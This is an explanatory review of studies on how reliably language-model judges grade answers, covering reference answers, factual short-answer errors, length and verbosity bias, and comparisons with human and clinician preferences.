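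The weaker judges gained most from GPT-4o's references, and Llama 3.1 70B gained almost nothing. This is expected if a reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks, since GPT-4o has more knowledge than a 7B model but not much more than the best judges here. Shi and colleagues report that human-edited references also helped frontier judges on a set of pairs in which the wrong answer looks appealing. On that set, GPT-4o's references raised the 11 weaker judges from 67.8% to 74.9%, about twice the gain on the ordinary pairs from the same source.

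The prompt also needs to explain how to use the reference. When Shi and colleagues added one to the basic prompt with little guidance, average accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 74.0%. A reference written by the judge itself gave 73.3%. Self-written references had worked so well on GPT-4's arithmetic but did little here, perhaps because a weak judge's own answer to an open question gives it little to check against. The best prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage anything that went beyond it. That last instruction directly opposes verbosity bias, but it could also penalise a good answer that includes more than the reference.

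### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer can make up for gaps in a judge's knowledge. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference graded accurately even on questions they had first answered wrongly. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reference conflicts with the judge's prior knowledge.

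In one experiment, researchers took questions from four factoid datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For a question about how many campuses the University of California has, they changed the reference from 10 to 126. The judge then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. It was told to grade against the reference provided, so it should have accepted "126" and rejected "10".

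They made the false references in two ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type from another question, and a plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5. The table gives results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted answers that match the swapped reference | Accepted answers that contradict it |
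|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers, one because it contradicted the reference and the other apparently because it was false. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted about three quarters of the answers that contradicted the reference, because they were true. The paper's abstract describes this failure as common to a broad set of judges, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A version of Qwen 3 30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

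SciQ with random swaps is the most extreme case, with GPT-4o losing 48.7 points. It lost 22.0 points with plausible swaps on the same questions. The drops were also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a judge is likely to have weaker beliefs.

Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the 48.7-point drop to 34.1 points, while having it reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee, Hwang and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge explicitly rejected the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the answer matching the reference was therefore incorrect.

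Outside an experiment, that could be the better verdict, because real reference answers are sometimes wrong or out of date. In ordinary grading, it is more worrying that a mistaken judge might overrule a correct reference and accept a wrong answer that matches its own. Another of the paper's tests suggests that this is less common. It uses only questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and compares grading against that reference with grading against the judge's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same, so the judges followed the original reference about as well as their own answers. They seem to overrule a reference mainly when it contradicts something they have learned well.

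## What goes wrong when judges grade short factual questions?

Judges accept some wrong answers to short factual questions and reject some right ones, and they make more of both errors when the answers are long. These questions should be the easiest to grade, because the right answer is a name, a date or a number, and the prompt usually includes it as a reference answer.

### A judge that ranked two systems in the wrong order

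Kamalloo and colleagues used 301 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Twelve systems gave 1,490 different answers to them. Two of the researchers marked every answer without knowing which system had written it, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those cases.

Two of the twelve systems were the versions of InstructGPT described earlier, with and without examples in the prompt. The version without examples tended to reply in long statements with extra information. The table shows the share of answers that each grader marked correct. BEM is a small classifier trained to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent.

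| Grader | InstructGPT without examples | InstructGPT with examples |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| InstructGPT | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| People | 71.4% | 75.8% |

People preferred the version with examples by 4.4 points. InstructGPT, acting as the judge, preferred the wordier version by 9.3 points. GPT-4 missed the difference and gave the two versions the same score.

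Human graders marked 86 of the wordier version's answers wrong. In 47 of these, Kamalloo and colleagues found claims that they could not attribute to any source. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, the model named Jack Nicholson in a detailed reply, although he won in 1976. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47 answers, BEM 18 and GPT-4 nine.

False rejections hid part of this problem. The InstructGPT judge accepted 232 of the wordier version's answers, of which at least 30 were wrong. So it accepted at most 202 of the 215 right answers and falsely rejected at least 13. Its score was only 5.7 points too high because these false rejections offset some of the wrong answers it accepted. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives at least 17 false rejections, which explains how its score could be too low even though it accepted some invented claims.

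The judge overrated only the system that wrote long answers. Its scores were 2.3 to 4.7 points lower than people's for the ten systems that search for passages before answering, and 8.0 points lower for the version of InstructGPT with examples.

This pattern fits a verbosity or concreteness bias but does not prove one, because nobody shortened the wrong answers and graded them again. The paper also gives no separate acceptance rate for the other 39 wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the unsupported claims made acceptance more likely. InstructGPT was grading its own answers and may have accepted false claims because of the same errors that led it to generate them.

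Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test on 444 older quiz questions. Both the InstructGPT judge and GPT-4 ranked the version without examples first, while people ranked it second. This time the InstructGPT judge did not overrate that wordier version, so it must have got the order wrong by underrating the other one.

#### "No, the candidate is correct"

GPT-4 also made errors unrelated to length. It replied "No, the candidate is correct" to two right answers that were missing from the reference list. A program that reads only the first word would record a rejection, while one that searches for "correct" would record an acceptance.

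It also rejected two answers that exactly matched a reference answer, including "Jermaine Jackson" for a question about who sings with Michael Jackson on "Somebody's Watching Me". Kamalloo and colleagues attribute this to the judge's overconfidence in its own memory, the same failure that appears when researchers swap the reference answers. It did not grade two more answers, responding that it needed more context, and one of them was entirely made up.

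All three graders often rejected right answers. Of the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected, GPT-4 also rejected 137 (28%), the InstructGPT judge 149 (30%) and BEM 217 (44%). All three did poorly on questions with several valid answers, where the reference list is often incomplete.

### Long answers that are right

Length can also make a judge reject a correct answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) built a dataset, EVOUNA, from five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 trivia questions. People marked all the answers, and GPT-3.5 then graded them against the reference answers with a yes or no.

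The table shows the results for Natural Questions. DPR + FiD is an older system that finds passages and replies in a few words. Bing Chat was Microsoft's search chatbot. A token is a word or part of a word. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures for precision, recall and human scores.

| System | Average length in tokens | Judge's accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
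|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 4.8 | 93.6% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 84.1% | 17% | 13% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 82.2% | 19% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 80.9% | 20% | 15% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 69.5% | 35% | 12% |

The judge's accuracy was 24.1 points lower on the longest answers than on the shortest. Two people who graded the same sample of Bing Chat's answers agreed on 95.5% of them, so the answers were not hard for people to grade.

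Almost all of the fall came from false rejections, which rose from 4.0% of all answers for DPR + FiD to 28.1% for Bing Chat. False acceptances stayed at about 2.4% of all answers, but Bing Chat gave fewer wrong answers that could be accepted. The judge accepted 12% of Bing Chat's wrong answers and 8% of DPR + FiD's. It was therefore worse at recognising both right and wrong answers when they were long.

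These errors distorted the scores. People marked 79.9% of Bing Chat's answers correct and 68.9% of DPR + FiD's. The judge gave Bing Chat 54.1%, the lowest score of the five systems, and DPR + FiD 67.3%, the highest. Searching each answer for the reference string would have graded Bing Chat's answers more accurately than the judge did, with an accuracy of 82.3%.

When Wang and colleagues grouped all the answers by length, the judge's accuracy was 90% for answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% for 36 to 70 tokens and 40% for the longest answers, of about 175 tokens or more. Guessing would give 50%. The groups also differ in their questions and systems, so length may not explain all of the decline.

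#### Why the judge rejected them

Wang and colleagues sorted 100 of the judge's errors on Bing Chat's answers by type. In 47 of them, the judge failed to recognise the reference answer when it was worded differently. Only six were cases of what they call misleading emphasis, in which a correct detail draws attention away from a wrong main claim. This is the type of error closest to concreteness bias. Their example is the answer "Oxygen, which makes up about 78% of the atmosphere" to a question about the main gas in Earth's atmosphere. The percentage is right for nitrogen, the correct answer.

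Another possible explanation, though unlikely to be the main one, is that the judge was stricter about false details than the people were. The human markers were told to grade only the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it, but the judge's prompt did not include this rule. If the judge rejected a correct name because of a false explanation, the study would count that as a mistake. However, when Wang and colleagues told the judge to ignore background information, its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers fell further, to 65.7%.

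Having the judge reason step by step raised its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 80.4% but lowered its accuracy on DPR + FiD's short answers from 93.6% to 90.2%.

The study provides little evidence about citations, because Wang and colleagues removed the source lists and special symbols from Bing Chat's answers before grading. They also removed closing questions, such as offers of more information, which the judge might have tried to answer instead of giving a verdict.

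#### Opposite errors from the same model

The first study's InstructGPT judge and the second study's GPT-3.5 judge are the same model, text-davinci-003. In both studies, it graded its own replies to questions from Natural Questions. It was too generous in the first, scoring them 77.1% when people scored them 71.4%, and too harsh in the second, scoring them 58.8% when people scored them 65.5%.

The grading prompts may explain part of this. Kamalloo and colleagues gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Wang and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct "according to the question and golden answers", which may have led the judge to look for a closer match to the reference.

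The human graders in the two studies also followed different standards. In the first study, they could accept a correct answer that wasn't in the reference list. In the second, they graded by the references even when a reference contained a factual error, and they left out questions whose answers change over time. So neither result shows whether long answers will score too high or too low with another prompt.

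### Answers with too little detail

A judge can agree closely with people overall and still miss most errors of one kind. Thakur and colleagues tested judges on nine models' answers to 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA. In the earlier version of their paper, GPT-4 Turbo reached a kappa of 84 on a scale of 100, 12 points below the agreement among people. In the later version, it reached 87 on Scott's pi, compared with 96 for people.

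They then classified errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model. The table shows how often two judges correctly rejected four kinds of wrong answer:

| What is wrong with the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a wrong name | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| It gives too many names | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| It gives too few names | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| It is under-specified | 33.9% | 23.3% |

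An under-specified answer contains only part of the required information. The paper's example is a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I", and the under-specified answer leaves out the numbers after the last three names.

Many people would accept that answer, since the question makes clear which Edward and Mary it means. Some of the judges' errors may therefore reflect a strict marking rule. The paper's shares for the different error types also add up to about 131%, so it is unclear how many answers the 33.9% is based on.

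This result suggests that judges tend to accept an answer that is roughly right, whether or not it looks thorough. It does not test verbosity bias, because the prompts told the chat models to answer succinctly and an under-specified answer has too little detail.

Thakur and colleagues estimated this leniency with a simple model. A judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊. For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates are 0.87 and 0.69, which imply:

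wrong answers accepted = (1 − 0.87) × 0.69 ≈ 9%

right answers rejected = (1 − 0.87) × (1 − 0.69) ≈ 4%

Since P₊ is above 0.5, the judge leans towards accepting answers when it errs. It could still produce more false rejections than false acceptances if right answers greatly outnumbered wrong ones. Llama 2 70B was far more lenient, with a P₊ of 0.99.

Llama 2 70B also accepted many answers that were just "Yes" or "Sure", whatever the question was. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an answer unrelated to the question may evaluate one of the reference answers instead. If so, an answer with no detail can lead the judge to hallucinate a verdict.

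### When the name is right but a detail is false

The grading rules can determine whether a verdict is a mistake. In SimpleQA, an answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An answer that contradicts the reference in any way is incorrect, even if it hedges. An answer that neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it is graded "not attempted".

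Wei and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that names Malia and Sasha but adds that the writer isn't sure is correct. A much longer answer that also gives their full names and birth dates is correct too. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, because the third name contradicts the reference.

These rules can be applied to the award question from earlier sections. Suppose the candidate answer begins "Michio Sugeno received the award in 2010" and then adds one of these invented sentences:

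| Added sentence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have to check this." | Correct | Doubt is allowed if the right name is there |
| "The award is named after Frank Rosenblatt." | Correct | It is true and contradicts nothing |
| "He won it for inventing the transistor." | Correct, by the definition | It is false but does not contradict the name |
| "He shared it with Alan Whitcombe." | Incorrect | It adds a second winner |
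| "Or it may have been Alan Whitcombe." | Incorrect | A hedged contradiction still counts |

The sentence about the transistor is the difficult case. Sugeno did not invent it, but the reference answer is only "Michio Sugeno", so the claim does not contradict it. By the definition, the whole answer is correct.

The full prompt is less clear. Its line on hedging allows a guess only if the response contains "no incorrect information or contradictions". A judge could read this as a ban on any false statement and mark the answer incorrect. The example with birth dates doesn't settle this, because its dates are correct.

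The prompt adapted from *Cortex* in the first section tells the judge to fail an answer if it adds a false statement. The human markers in EVOUNA would accept the same answer because its direct response to the question is right. A benchmark score can therefore change with the grading rule, even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

A strict rule would also be hard to apply consistently. The reference can't help the judge check the claim about the transistor, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. It would probably catch this claim but miss an invented prize sum or a false date for the ceremony. Under the lenient rule, a model that gives the right name followed by five false claims scores as well as one that gives only the name. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the extra claims are accurate, but this isn't verbosity bias, because the judge gives no credit for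 them.

The SimpleQA rules also explicitly allow an answer to leave out information that is clear from the question, so "Michelle" is a full answer to a question about the name of Barack Obama's wife. Under this rule, the Tudor answer would probably pass.

#### How well the SimpleQA judge follows the rules

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. This is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%. They did not formally study the judge or report how many of the 300 answers were long.

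In a separate check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers examined those 56 and found that 15 were right. The judge had thus rejected about 1.6% of the right answers, but more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes. The researchers did not examine the answers it had accepted, so they would have missed any false acceptances. Grading errors of either kind also affect measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

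### Questions about a passage

Judging is easier when the judge can read a passage that contains the answer. Ho and colleagues tested judges in this setting in 2025, using four datasets. Qwen 2.5 72B's marks had a correlation of 0.85 with human marks, but Llama 3.3 70B's reached only 0.75 and Mistral 7B's 0.65.

The choice of judge could change a system's score by a lot. On one dataset, the older Mistral 7B v0.1 answered the questions, and three judges each graded the answers that didn't match the reference exactly. The older model's total score was 57.9% with Qwen as the judge, 65.6% with Mistral and 80.5% with Llama.

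The best judge's correlation with people was lowest, 0.72, on answers from Mixtral 8x7B, which rarely matched the reference exactly. But it was 0.85 on answers from Mistral 7B v0.1, which also rarely matched, so extra words alone don't explain where the judge had trouble. Exact matches are only a rough guide to wordiness, and a correlation doesn't show whether the judge wrongly accepted answers or wrongly rejected them.

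Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions and left 39 out of the human marks because their reference answers were faulty. The 0.85 figure therefore describes grading with sound references. A judge given a faulty reference could reject a right answer while following its instructions.

### Right answers with extra information

*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) has a separate label for correct answers that include unsupported additions. Its 1,543 questions, in Russian and English, test whether assistants remember facts from long conversations. Many have short answers, but some require reasoning across several conversations.

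The judge compares each answer with a reference and chooses one of four labels: wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with extra information that neither the question nor the reference supports. The last two count as correct in the final score, so an answer that names the right person but adds an unsupported detail passes, as it would under SimpleQA's definition.

A linguist examined the cases in which the judge's verdict differed from the human label, 77 for POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, and 96 for DeepSeek-R1, which graded the English answers. In the table, "over-informative" describes an answer that is correct but adds unsupported information.

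| Human label and judge's label | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-informative, judged correct | 8 | 3 | None |
| Wrong, judged correct | 2 | 21 | Too high |
| Wrong, judged over-informative | 19 | 11 | Too high |
| Incomplete, judged correct or over-informative | 0 | 4 | Too high |
| Correct, judged wrong or incomplete | 21 | 10 | Too low |
| Over-informative, judged wrong or incomplete | 16 | 1 | Too low |
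| Other confusions | 11 | 46 | None |

Judging an over-informative answer correct doesn't affect the score, because both labels count as a pass. Judging a wrong answer over-informative is more serious, because the judge must have found the key meaning of the reference in an answer that lacked it. This error accounts for 19 of POLLUX's 21 false acceptances and 11 of DeepSeek-R1's 36.

Some of these verdicts may be hallucinated labels, or the judge may have misread what the reference required. The table does not show whether extra detail caused the errors, because it leaves out the wrong answers that the judges correctly rejected.

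Judges also rejected some correct answers because of extra information. POLLUX rejected 16 over-informative answers, 13 of them as incomplete, although over-informative answers by definition contain everything the question requires. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only one.

Overall, POLLUX made 37 false rejections and 21 false acceptances, which lowers the score by about 1.0 point. DeepSeek-R1 made 11 false rejections and 36 false acceptances, which raises it by about 1.6 points. Shevtsova and colleagues excluded some cases from the DeepSeek-R1 analysis, so its figure is less certain. The two judges also graded different languages, which may partly explain their opposite tendencies.

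In 21 of its errors, POLLUX gave mostly plausible reasoning but a verdict that didn't follow from it. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in 2023 when it wrote "No, the candidate is correct".

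## What goes wrong when judges grade open questions?

Judges sometimes give high marks to a long answer that covers the topic broadly but barely addresses the question. This mistake is harder to confirm on an open question than on a factoid question, where anyone can check the answer for the right name or date. It is harder still to show that the answer's length caused the high mark.

One difficulty is that a longer answer can include content the question needs. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, reports scores for 525 answers on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers against a list of criteria. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 because they left out points that the criteria required. The average was 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000, so a grader that preferred longer answers here would mostly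 have been right.

A reference answer isn't enough to check whether a judge graded an open question correctly, because it is only one of many acceptable answers. Asking people isn't enough either, because they also tend to like long answers.

### Scores and length on three sets of questions

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 answers from seven language models and had people score 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The graders had to look for missing details and excessive redundancy, so padding should not have earned points.

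The questions came from three datasets. ASQA has factual questions that can be read in more than one way, so a full answer covers several facts. WikiEval has factual questions written from 50 Wikipedia pages. ANTIQUE, the only dataset made up mainly of open questions, has questions that people posted on Yahoo! Answers. Most of these questions ask for reasons, instructions or evidence.

The table shows how closely each automatic score followed the human scores. The figures are rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in the two texts. The fine-grained prompt gave GPT-4o more detailed grading instructions than the coarse one.

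| Grader | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 11.4 | −7.9 | 55.8 |
| BERTScore | 16.2 | −24.4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o, coarse prompt | 42.0 | 83.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o, fine-grained prompt | 55.0 | 85.2 | 49.0 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore worked well on WikiEval, where the references specify the answer, but on ANTIQUE they tended to rank worse answers higher. Both gave longer answers lower scores, since extra text weakens the match with the reference. GPT-4o did far better than either metric on ANTIQUE. On ASQA, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 scored 33.0 and 32.4, while a simple program that searched the text for the short reference answers scored 41.4.

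The ANTIQUE figures probably overstate how well GPT-4o grades answers. Its correlation averages 61.0 with the coarse prompt and 70.6 with the fine-grained one when calculated separately for each of the seven models' answers. The higher figures in the table seem to come from ranking all the answers together, which a judge can do well just by telling strong models from weak ones. The fine-grained prompt still helped on ANTIQUE and ASQA, but not on WikiEval.

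#### Two conclusions about length

To test for length bias, Xian and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal groups by length. On ASQA and WikiEval, Claude 3.5 gave higher scores to longer answers. The average scores from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 stayed about level, but both judges gave fewer low scores to long answers. On ANTIQUE, both human and judge scores rose with length, but the judges' scores rose more.

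Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that the judges showed no significant length bias, but in their conclusion they write that judges tend to favour longer answers. The level averages on ASQA and WikiEval support the claim in the introduction, but the ANTIQUE results contradict it, and ANTIQUE is the best guide to open questions. The missing low scores also matter, because a bad long answer is likely to pass if a judge rarely gives long answers low scores.

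Nobody padded or shortened these answers, so the comparison with human scores is the only evidence that the judges gave too much credit.

GPT-4o may also have shown concreteness bias in this study. With the fine-grained prompt, it tended to favour answers with rarer words, whereas human scores on ANTIQUE and WikiEval had no clear link to word rarity. GPT-4o may therefore have been responding to technical vocabulary. The judges also agreed with people slightly better on informativeness than on correctness.

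### Do judges like length more than people do?

Other studies that compare judges with people have conflicting results. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models on questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 each compared 21,690 pairs of answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened for gaps above 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, because many models write poorly in these languages.

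*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports that language-model judges favored longer responses more than people did. Its measure of this preference was 17.3% for the language-model judges and 12.9% for people.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, studied six judges and tried to separate length from other features of an answer. They assume that a judge's score depends on the human score plus a correction for each feature:

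Zˡ = βZʰ + γX

Zˡ is the judge's underlying score, Zʰ is the human one, and X holds features such as text length, creativity and bold type. A negative γ for length means that when people like two answers equally, the judge scores the longer one lower. All six judges had a negative γ for length on both datasets. For GPT-4.1 it was −0.39 on BigGen Bench and −0.54 on Chatbot Arena, and for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano it was −0.83 and −2.05. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern.

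So these judges valued length less than people did. The difference was not statistically significant for technical questions on Chatbot Arena, though the sample there was smaller.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them wordier and had people and models compare the versions. The choices of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness, which here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

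| Study | Answers compared | Who favoured longer answers more |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | Models' ordinary answers, ten Indian languages | People, slightly |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Models' ordinary answers, mostly general requests | People |
| *MTalk-Bench* | Spoken dialogue | Judges |
| Xian and colleagues, ANTIQUE | Models' ordinary answers to forum questions | Judges |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Answers rewritten to be wordier | Judges |

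#### Why the results differ

Watts and colleagues counted how often the longer answer won, so their figure includes the effects of everything that tends to come with length, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues held other features constant. They found that judges on Chatbot Arena liked bold type more than people did, which fits the formatting preferences described earlier. If long answers also contain more bold type, a simple count could show judges favouring long answers even though they give less credit for length itself. Maia Polo and colleagues' results are still only associations, because they did not change any answers.

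Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers, which should give clearer evidence about padding, but their example of a wordy answer adds details as well as words. The short version is a single sentence on how exercise improves health, while the long version mentions jogging, "at least 30 minutes daily" and cortisol levels. A judge that prefers the long version could be responding to these details, which a reader might reasonably want.

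Judges do not always reward specific material. On questions about language technology, they preferred the vaguer answers more often than people did. A broad answer can look complete while containing few facts, so a judge that rewards coverage may favour it over a specific one.

Results also depend on the judge and the prompt. Xian and colleagues' human graders scored correctness and informativeness separately, while many pairwise prompts require a single overall verdict. In their study, GPT-4o gave more high scores when the prompt was shorter. A comparison between one judge and one group of people is therefore weak evidence about other judges. The human graders also differ across studies, from native speakers hired for the task to visitors to a chatbot website.

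### A dataset of 1.3 million preferences

A larger sample would help only if it recorded the right information. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences on about 300,000 open questions in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They combined three existing collections and used a language model to remove prompts that didn't call for a detailed explanation. Most of the source material comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where votes are used in place of direct comparisons. The dataset treats one reply as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got a higher score.

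They then scored pairs of answers on nine criteria: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted differences between two answers, predicted the human preference 68.3% of the time. GPT-4o reached 69.4%, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine criteria raised its accuracy only to 69.8%.

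The simple regression model still relies on a language model's judgments. A language model scored the answers for coherence and completeness, which had the largest positive weights in the regression, 0.59 and 0.41. If that language model gives long answers too much credit for completeness, the regression can inherit the bias. Jahan and colleagues nevertheless describe the regression as unaffected by verbosity bias.

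Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. The weights are not strictly comparable because the criteria use different scales, but false claims seem to have had little influence on these preferences. Forum voters may not notice them.

#### 248 long answers and 171 short ones

Jahan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favour longer answers and that Llama 4 Scout is nearly balanced. GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference on 419 pairs of answers and chose the longer answer in 248 of them. Gemini chose the longer answer in 248 of 432 disagreements, and Llama in 232 of 431.

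These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often people preferred the longer answer. The length bias measure that Zou and colleagues use, the difference between a judge's accuracy on the two kinds of pair, avoids this problem. The table applies it to GPT-4o's 419 disagreements under two assumptions about the 1,416 test pairs:

| Assumed share of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy on those pairs | Accuracy on the other pairs | Length bias in points |
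|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79.9% | 56.2% | +23.7 |
| 40% | 69.8% | 70.8% | −1.0 |

The same counts could therefore come from a strongly biased judge or an unbiased one. People preferred longer answers in most of the other studies, which makes a real bias more likely, but the published counts can't confirm it.

Jahan and colleagues also tested whether small changes in wording affected GPT-4o. A program that replaced important words with synonyms reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and one that inserted, deleted or swapped letters reduced it by 10.7%. Both programs picked changes that fooled a smaller model, so ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm. The changes left the content alone, so GPT-4o's verdicts evidently depended partly on wording and spelling, though a reader might also mark down an answer full of misspellings.

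Some of the judges' preferences were also inconsistent. Given three answers, a judge might prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, which could not happen if it ranked all three on a single scale, such as quality or length. Such cycles occurred in 4.7% of the tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Reports thousands of words long

Most tests of judges use answers of a few hundred tokens or less. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier tests whose answers average between 94 and 446 tokens. Answers in its own test, LongJudgeBench, average 9,250 tokens. LongJudgeBench covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews, and includes expert judgments for comparison.

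Chen and colleagues ran eight judges, each with up to four kinds of prompt. The best combination of judge and prompt, Qwen3-Max with a reference, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average over all combinations was 56.4%. They also counted it as an error when a prompt was too long for the judge or the judge refused to grade, so some of the errors were not mistakes of judgement.

Longer texts were harder to grade on some tasks but not on others. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into quarters by length and tested four of the stronger judges without references or grading criteria. Accuracy generally fell with length on one set of research reports, on the scientific surveys and on the reasoning tasks. On the other set of research reports, it peaked in the second quarter. On creative writing it did not fall, and some judges did better on the longer texts. The analysis does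 not show whether the judges' errors favoured the longer text.

#### A report that missed the question

One case comes closer to verbosity bias. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report answering the question was about 12,000 tokens long and covered Gaussian's commands, another program and other general topics. It had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max scored the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

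In another case, the user asked how Anthropic had implemented a feature called Streamable HTTP. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mainly described a different way of streaming data. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. The judge missed that the report was off topic because it lacked the relevant knowledge, and it might have overrated a short report with the same mistake too.

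Chen and colleagues blame the first error on superficial coverage. That is a reasonable reading, but they did not have the judge grade a shorter version of the report, so we can't tell from this case how much the report's length contributed.

### Grading for correctness and grading for preference

As in the studies described earlier, references in LongJudgeBench helped most when only one answer was right. On the reasoning tasks, where the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, adding a reference raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. On one set of research reports, where the judge had to match experts' views of overall quality, adding a reference raised average accuracy only from 41.8% to 42.1%. The creative writing tasks had no suitable references.

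Whether a preference for long answers is an error depends on the judge's task. Suppose one answer explains inflation correctly in 80 words, while another takes 400 words and adds helpful examples but gets one date wrong. A reader may prefer the long answer, and a judge meant to predict that preference should choose it, but a judge that marks answers as fully correct or not must reject it because of the wrong date.

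Maia Polo and colleagues argue that, if the goal is to match people, a judge should be corrected relative to human preferences. Entirely removing its preference for longer answers would make it match people who share that preference less closely. This approach is right for predicting which answer users will choose, but the answer they prefer isn't necessarily more accurate, and Watts and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it is.

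Watts and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in which people had found made-up claims in both. GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of these pairs, while people did so in 53%. Picking a winner is not always a mistake, since one bad answer can be better than another, but GPT-4 seemed to be more easily misled by confident false claims. People and GPT-4 chose the longer answer almost equally often, so comparing them only on that measure would not reveal this difference.

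The people in the study may also have checked fewer facts when they compared answers. They said comparing two answers was easier because they didn't have to examine every aspect of a response. When they rated single answers for made-up claims, they had to search online, which took longer.

#### Doctors' preferences and their own ratings

Expert graders also choose answers for reasons other than accuracy. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 cases in which more than 736 clinicians compared two medical answers without knowing which model had written each one. The preferred answers were systematically longer. In some cases, the same clinician also rated both answers for accuracy, and in 39.0% of these the preferred answer was rated no more accurate than the other.

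But clinicians rarely preferred an answer that they considered less accurate. This happened in only 2.1% of the comparisons. The remaining 36.9% were cases where they rated both answers equally accurate, so something else decided their choice. Where the ratings differed, the clinicians chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time:

61.0 / (61.0 + 2.1) ≈ 0.967

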